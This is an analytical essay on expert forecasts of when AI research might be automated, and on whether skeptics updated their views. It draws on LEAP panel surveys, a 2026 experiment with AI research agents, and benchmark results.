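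Readers can avoid some of these difficulties by looking at arguments that don't depend on trust. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that an AI could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least for a model below the state of the art. He has obvious reasons to believe in the company's plans, but his evidence comes mainly from published papers and released products. Readers can examine that evidence for themselves, so Clark's job is no reason to dismiss the forecast.

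### Academics who defend caution in print

Narayanan and Kapoor, probably the best-known academic defenders of caution, name specific obstacles but base much of their case on history. They compare AI to electricity and argue that powerful technologies change society slowly because people and institutions take a long time to adapt. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly improves AI, would follow this pattern.

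They also name obstacles. Prospect magazine mentions their studies of hospital AI that often failed in real use, and their point that self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan raises a similar obstacle, arguing that real-world testing is slow.

Most of this is about AI's effects on society and applies poorly to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their slow timelines would hold even if AI's abilities kept advancing rapidly. But an AI company that wants to automate its own research can give a new model to its staff the day it's ready, without waiting for hospitals or regulators.

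In September 2025, they wrote that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement because more research problems remained unsolved than they had once realized. They also suggested that AI researchers might be unusually bad at finding new approaches. They conceded that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrived.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects to using past technologies as the reference class for AI. It argues that the case for doing so jumps from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is a good objection, because something unprecedented can also arrive gradually.

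Other published caution is about grander predictions than the automation of AI research. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, mock writers who treat general AI as a philosopher's stone that will remove the faults of human institutions. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that AI is transforming research jobs and doubts only that this will cause a sudden takeoff. Neither claim gives much reason to expect AI research to be automated late.

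The strongest academic case for a late date is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026). The team gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

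The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed badly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' opening ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' own early approaches, but the agents responded poorly when those ideas didn't work. One agent ruled out six approaches in the first 14 hours, then never fundamentally changed course again in the remaining 110 or so. AI reviewers rejected every draft and noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unused.

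Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw most of the same failures. Unlike the agent in the original run, this one spent its money too quickly, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

These results are compatible with Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month. People supervised that work and could redirect Claude when it got stuck, while the agents in the experiment had no such help.

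Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited that model's abilities in advanced AI research.

The core team's beliefs are another possible source of bias. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's members are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon, and that this could have affected how they designed the experiment and interpreted the results. Some of their co-authors held different views and disagreed about why the agents had failed. The team released the reviews, and the agents' logs for the paper that had since become public, so that others could check the team's interpretation.

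The experiment also suggests that this particular doubt would go away if an agent could notice that its approach was failing, start again, and produce a paper that the original authors would accept. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with stronger models.

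## Whether views moved when the evidence did

Someone who doubts automation because of a particular obstacle should expect automation sooner once AI overcomes that obstacle. Between the summer of 2025 and the end of 2026, AI did several things that most experts had thought were years away, so it should now be possible to see whether the doubters changed their views. The best evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly. Interviews and one-off surveys record each person's view only once, so they can't show whether it changed. Forty-one of LEAP's 76 computer scientists are professors.

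### How far a forecast should move

A forecast is an average of what someone would believe if a piece of evidence turned up and what they would believe if it didn't:

P(*A*) = P(*E*) × P(*A* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*A* | not *E*)

Suppose a professor thinks there is a one in three chance that an AI will solve a third of some very hard programming problems by the end of 2026. If that happens, the professor would give AI research a 40% chance of being automated by 2040, and if it doesn't, a 10% chance. The professor's forecast is then 20% today, and it should double to 40% if an AI solves a third of the problems by then.

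If the professor had been 90% sure of *E*, the forecast would already have been 37%, and the same success should raise it by only 3 points. A doubter whose forecast doesn't change may therefore have expected the success, or may have thought it irrelevant. We can tell whether people reacted too little only if we know what they expected beforehand, and LEAP's panelists recorded their expectations in writing.

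### What the panel expected in late 2025

LEAP's fourth wave, on AI research and development, ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives these median forecasts from the experts:

| Question | Starting point | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | One problem in 15 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 |
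| Share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies with at most a year's experience | 7% | Still close to 7% in 2040 |
| Value of the top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million | $20 million by the end of 2030 |
| Three companies with five or fewer employees, each worth at least $10 billion | | 50% chance by the end of 2032 |
| Power capacity of the world's largest class of data centers | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |

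The institute treated the programming test as a sign of whether AI could soon play an active part in improving itself, and the hiring and valuation questions as signs of how that would affect companies. None of these questions is about when machines will take over AI research.

Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the hard problems on the programming test, a score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. When researchers introduced the test in 2025, the best models solved none of its hard problems without outside tools. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI's progress.

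A reader objected in the comments that the relevant set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two, so the experts were off by three problems. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the number AI could solve. These small numbers are a good reason not to put much weight on the exact score. But the experts were forecasting for the whole of 2026, allowing for another year of new models, and still guessed too low.

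The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives a median for all the experts together but not for computer scientists alone. In the first three waves, though, the institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts with one another on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and the comparisons overlap, so the other 12 or so may also be due to chance.

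The professors' median was therefore probably close to the panel's, but individual experts still disagreed a great deal. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Knowing an expert's profession does little to help predict their view.

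### The reasons behind the forecasts

The fourth wave's summary includes few written reasons, and most of them are about business. Some panelists expected companies to replace junior staff with contractors and AI tools, while others blamed the wider economy for weak hiring. Some thought a bubble explained the high valuations and the rush to build data centers. Others expected AI agents to let companies raise revenue without adding staff. Calling something a bubble is closer to general caution than to a bottleneck argument, because it doesn't identify anything that AI can't do.

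The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers reasons much more fully. In August and September 2025, 277 experts, including 63 computer scientists, predicted what share of the panel's experts would call each of seven weaknesses a serious limitation of the best AI systems at the end of 2030.

| Weakness | Median predicted share | A reason for expecting it to last |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one doesn't know) and continual learning | 55% | Nobody has a clear method for training it |
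| Generalization | 50% | The design of current models rules out success on truly new tasks |
| Embodiment | 50% | Robots supply too little real-world data |
| Hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) | 35% | It will still matter in medicine and law |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | Reasoning about a messy world needs new designs |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | Coordination over long periods remains hard |
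| Long-term memory | 20% | Working for years on end, as an expert does, is unsolved |

These are all named obstacles, as one would expect from a question about limitations. When the same panelists were asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, which have a long history, many of those with low forecasts argued from the base rate, pointing out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years. Others named an obstacle, and some gave low numbers for the early dates because the prize rules impose a two-year wait. The kind of reason an expert gives seems to depend a good deal on the question.

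It is also easier to tell whether some obstacles have been overcome than others. Several panelists wrote that AI needs "entirely new architectures", but companies can change a model's design in many ways, and the panelists didn't describe which changes would be enough. Metacognition is easier to test. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two research papers. The agents failed partly because they were bad at backing out of dead ends and at judging how good a paper had to be. An expert who named metacognition as an obstacle in 2025 therefore had little reason to drop that doubt by the following summer, however well AI did on programming tests.

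### What had changed by spring 2026

In the first wave, panelists had judged how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks inventions by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists answered the same question again in the eighth wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times:

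| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The experts' views moved slightly in the direction of the evidence. About three quarters of participants ended within one level of where they had started. Of the rest, 15% of participants moved up and 11% moved down by more than a level. With so many large moves in both directions, some of the change is probably noise from people who had forgotten their answers from nine months earlier.

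A small shift could still be reasonable. The scale measures AI's effect on society, and an expert can decide that AI research will be automated sooner without expecting hospitals and schools to change any faster. Superforecasters, who usually start from base rates, moved about twice as far as the experts. They started lower and ended close to the experts' view, so people who are cautious because of the past record can evidently still change their views.

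The panel also forecast when general AI would arrive. The institute defined general AI as a system on the market that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Such a system could do most of an AI researcher's work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

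The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including that chance lowers the probability of agreement by 2050 to about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057, when the conditional probability is 62.5%, halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. These results are approximate, because medians taken from different answers don't combine exactly. The institute had not published an earlier round of this question, so the answers don't show whether the experts' dates had moved.

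A shorter-term forecast shows whether the panel had learned from December. When the survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate, by METR's measure. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

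The median forecast was for about 1.2 doublings in more than eight months, but METR reported one doubling within three weeks. If the length of these tasks had doubled every four months, the pace one company scientist had assumed for tasks with a 50% success rate, it would have reached about 6.4 hours by the end of the year. So the experts had accepted the higher starting point but still expected slower growth from there. A single measurement can be above the trend, and growth may have slowed afterwards. But twice within six months, the typical expert greatly overestimated how long AI would take to reach a score.

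The ninth wave, which ended on June 10, covered risks such as cybercrime and large-scale disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) includes no new forecasts of how soon AI could do AI research. Both waves came before AI's mathematical breakthroughs in the autumn.

### Shares that looked like probabilities

One LEAP result needs careful reading because people have quoted it as a measure of how much experts doubt fast progress. The first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

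*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) pointed out that the survey asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning.

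An expert who is certain that progress will fall exactly between the slow and moderate scenarios, and who expects the panel to split evenly, would answer 50% for each. Another expert might think the two scenarios are equally likely to come true exactly as described, and expect the panel to be unanimous either way. This expert might average the two outcomes and also answer 50% for each. Identical answers can therefore reflect very different beliefs about AI.

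Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the design, saying that asking about the panel's later judgment lets the institute reward accurate answers. The institute nevertheless changed the wording by December 2, 2025. According to the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario was fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for stagnation, so the choices may have raised their expectations. Murphy replied that panelists only had to pick the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true.

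Both had a point about different parts of the scenario. The scenario also has AI rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems in 2030, but in mathematics AI had gone well beyond that by November 2026. The same isn't true of the household robots. The wording problem doesn't affect the eighth wave's question about general AI. That question also relied on the panel's later judgment, but it asked for the probability of one definite event, that a majority would agree.

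### What academics said would change their minds

Field and colleagues often asked their interviewees what evidence would change their minds. Such evidence or milestones came up in 22 of the 25 interviews, so at least six of the nine academics discussed them. The most common answer, given in eight interviews, was progress in coding. Five interviewees mentioned a demonstration that AI could do some piece of research by itself, even unreliably. But the published list names only two academics, a professor and a doctoral student.

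The professor, who worked at a Chinese university, proposed a test in which an AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all of them correct. The professor thought that would be enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that researchers use to build neural networks. If each line independently has a chance *e* of being wrong, the chance that all 10,000 are right is (1 − *e*)^10,000. To have even odds of passing, a programmer could make only about one mistake in 14,400 lines. Nobody is that accurate on a first attempt, so in practice passing depends on whether the AI can find and fix its own mistakes.

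In one sense AI has passed the milestone many times over, because the proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines that a computer has checked. But a proof checker catches every faulty step, and no such checker exists for most of what PyTorch does. Programmers test ordinary software on examples, which can miss errors. The professor could reasonably say that AI has met the milestone only for an unusual kind of code.

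The professor also wasn't very skeptical, and expected that once people became the bottleneck in research, companies would try to remove them "by all means". So we can't learn much about how skeptics respond to evidence from the fact that this milestone was reached.

The doctoral student's test is more informative because this student doubted that language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas. To pass, an AI would have to propose a new approach to *post-training*, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful one, and verify that it worked in models of about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The closest published result is probably the math training method that Si and colleagues' automated search found, but nobody had checked it at a larger scale.

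The student's milestone therefore seems not to have been met yet, at least in public. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this, since as late as October 2026 AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The student could consistently keep this doubt. Even an AI that passed the test would be making what the student called "non-trivial contributions" to AI research, which is still far from doing all of it.

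Some of the non-academics named tests relevant to the same doubt. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see models get better at judging research ideas, including ideas from areas whose papers they hadn't trained on. Models improved in roughly this way on Anthropic's test of research taste, though the test has limits. A nonprofit researcher would have been impressed by an AI that trained a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help, even if it couldn't do so reliably.

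### How the 2023 survey's milestones have fared

The 2023 survey of AI authors included three milestones that are parts of an AI researcher's job, so its forecasts can be checked piece by piece:

| Milestone | Forecast date for a 50% chance | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model from a one-sentence instruction | 2028 or earlier | AI outscored human experts on similar tasks in 2025 |
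| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 2035 | AI agents did all the engineering for two new studies |
| Investigate a given question and write an acceptable paper | 2042 | The same two studies failed as papers |

The evidence on fine-tuning comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, one of which is to fine-tune the small language model GPT-2. A score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with, and a score of 1 matches what human experts achieved. Epoch AI reports a best AI score of 1.13 at the end of 2025, based on five of the seven problems. The fine-tuning forecast was probably about right or slightly late, although the AI had starting code, which the survey's one-sentence instruction wouldn't provide.

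The predicted date for replicating a study now looks much too late. An agent that can do the engineering for an unpublished paper should find it easier to replicate a published one, which includes a description of what to build and what result to expect. This is an inference, not a test result, and a strict replication also requires getting right any details the paper leaves out.

The survey's date for writing a paper, 2042, has held up better. Kirgis and colleagues set agents almost the same task, and both of the agents' papers failed. AI may still manage it long before 2042, which is 16 years away. But the survey's respondents expected a long gap between doing the engineering and producing research worth publishing, and in the summer of 2026 there was such a gap.

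AI authors as a group had already changed their forecasts before any of this. Their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether they were responding to real progress or following the old habit of predicting such machines in 15 to 25 years. Habit alone would have kept the distance constant, but it shrank from 45 years to 24. That favors a response to real progress, although 24 years is also just inside the habitual range. If the next survey again puts the date about 24 years ahead, habit will look like the better explanation.

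Knowing the field has not obviously helped people forecast it. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters and specialists in AI and other risks made predictions on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute also reported that both had underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The low programming forecast of December 2025 repeated this mistake.

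People who distrust bold predictions also have some new support. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk as writing in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, which did not happen. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, so his prediction has another year to come true. At present, someone who went by the record of company leaders would correct forecasts in the opposite direction from someone who went by the record of experts.

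### Different timelines, similar predictions

If doubters were simply wrong about how fast AI improves, people who expect general AI soon should have made better short-term forecasts. A survey by the AI Digest allows a rough check. It collected forecasts of AI progress in 2025 from 421 people, and Epoch AI analyzed the results:

| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
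| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

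Epoch AI explains that someone may have a late date because they expect test scores to rise slowly, or because they think high scores are weak evidence of general ability. It contrasts Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that general AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how much they think the tests show about general ability. RE-Bench, for instance, gives quick, clear feedback on tidy problems, while a company's researchers work with millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. An expert like Erdil can therefore watch AI beat every test on schedule and have no reason to change the date.

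Real-world use of AI also grew faster than people expected, which weakens this defense. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Customers don't pay for test scores, so a doubter who thinks AI does well on tests but isn't very useful should have been surprised. Revenue is only loosely related to research ability, though.

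The survey is also weak evidence about professors who expect automation after 2060. The AI Digest recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so a timeline this group considers long would seem short at most universities.

### Doubters who reconsidered, and some who haven't

Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, offers an unusually clear example of someone dropping a reason for doubt when the evidence changed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. One reason was that the models didn't seem good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge. By August 2026 they had solved important open problems in mathematics, and he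 wrote that this reason clearly no longer applied.

De Neufville also had more direct evidence, since AI agents then held five of the top ten places in a forecasting competition. He works with a company that builds such agents, so he has an interest in their success. But he changed his view as one would hope, by stating an obstacle and then revising his conclusion when there was evidence that it was gone.

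Similarly clear reversals by academics about the automation of AI research are hard to find. The most striking mathematical results came only in the autumn, so some academics may have changed their minds but not yet written about it. Narayanan and Kapoor had little reason to drop their doubts about recursive self-improvement, because the agents did so badly in the 2026 experiment they helped run. But the planned repeat with stronger models could produce evidence against their view.

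### Evidence that fits both views

Participants in the Georgetown workshop tended to fall into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things. Toner and colleagues report as a key finding that it will be hard to settle the disagreement in advance with evidence, because each camp can use its assumptions to explain away results it didn't expect.

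The workshop considered two scenarios in which AI takes over a growing share of AI research. In one, each improvement makes the next come faster. In the other, the gains from each round are too small to drive further acceleration, and progress levels off. An outsider who saw only the growing share of automated work couldn't tell which was happening.

Bayes' rule shows how little such evidence should change a forecast. Suppose someone gives the fast view a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If AI leading a quarter of a company's research by August 2026 was 50% likely under the fast view and 40% likely under the slow view, seeing it happen should multiply those odds by only 1.25, which brings the chance to about 24%. A stronger test would be whether agents write an acceptable paper without help by the end of 2027. If that is 80% likely under the fast view and 20% likely under the slow view, success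 would multiply the original odds by four and bring the chance to 50%. These numbers are invented, but two doubters could use their own to work out in advance which results should change their views.

Toner and colleagues suggest looking for the more useful kind of evidence higher up a "ladder" of research skills, which runs from engineering through conducting experiments and having ideas to setting the direction of a research program. They knew of no tests for the top two rungs, but the time AI takes to climb from one rung to the next may give some indication of when it will reach the top.

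Companies could also report from their own records how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how often staff have to step in, or for what fraction of improvements an AI would deserve to be first author. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, that would support the view that research will still need people.

Most of these figures are secret, and some would arrive late. Toner and colleagues warn there may be little sign of progress on the top rungs until shortly before AI research is fully automated. So a doubter who waits for AI to show it can direct a research program may be waiting for the right evidence but have very little time to act once it appears.
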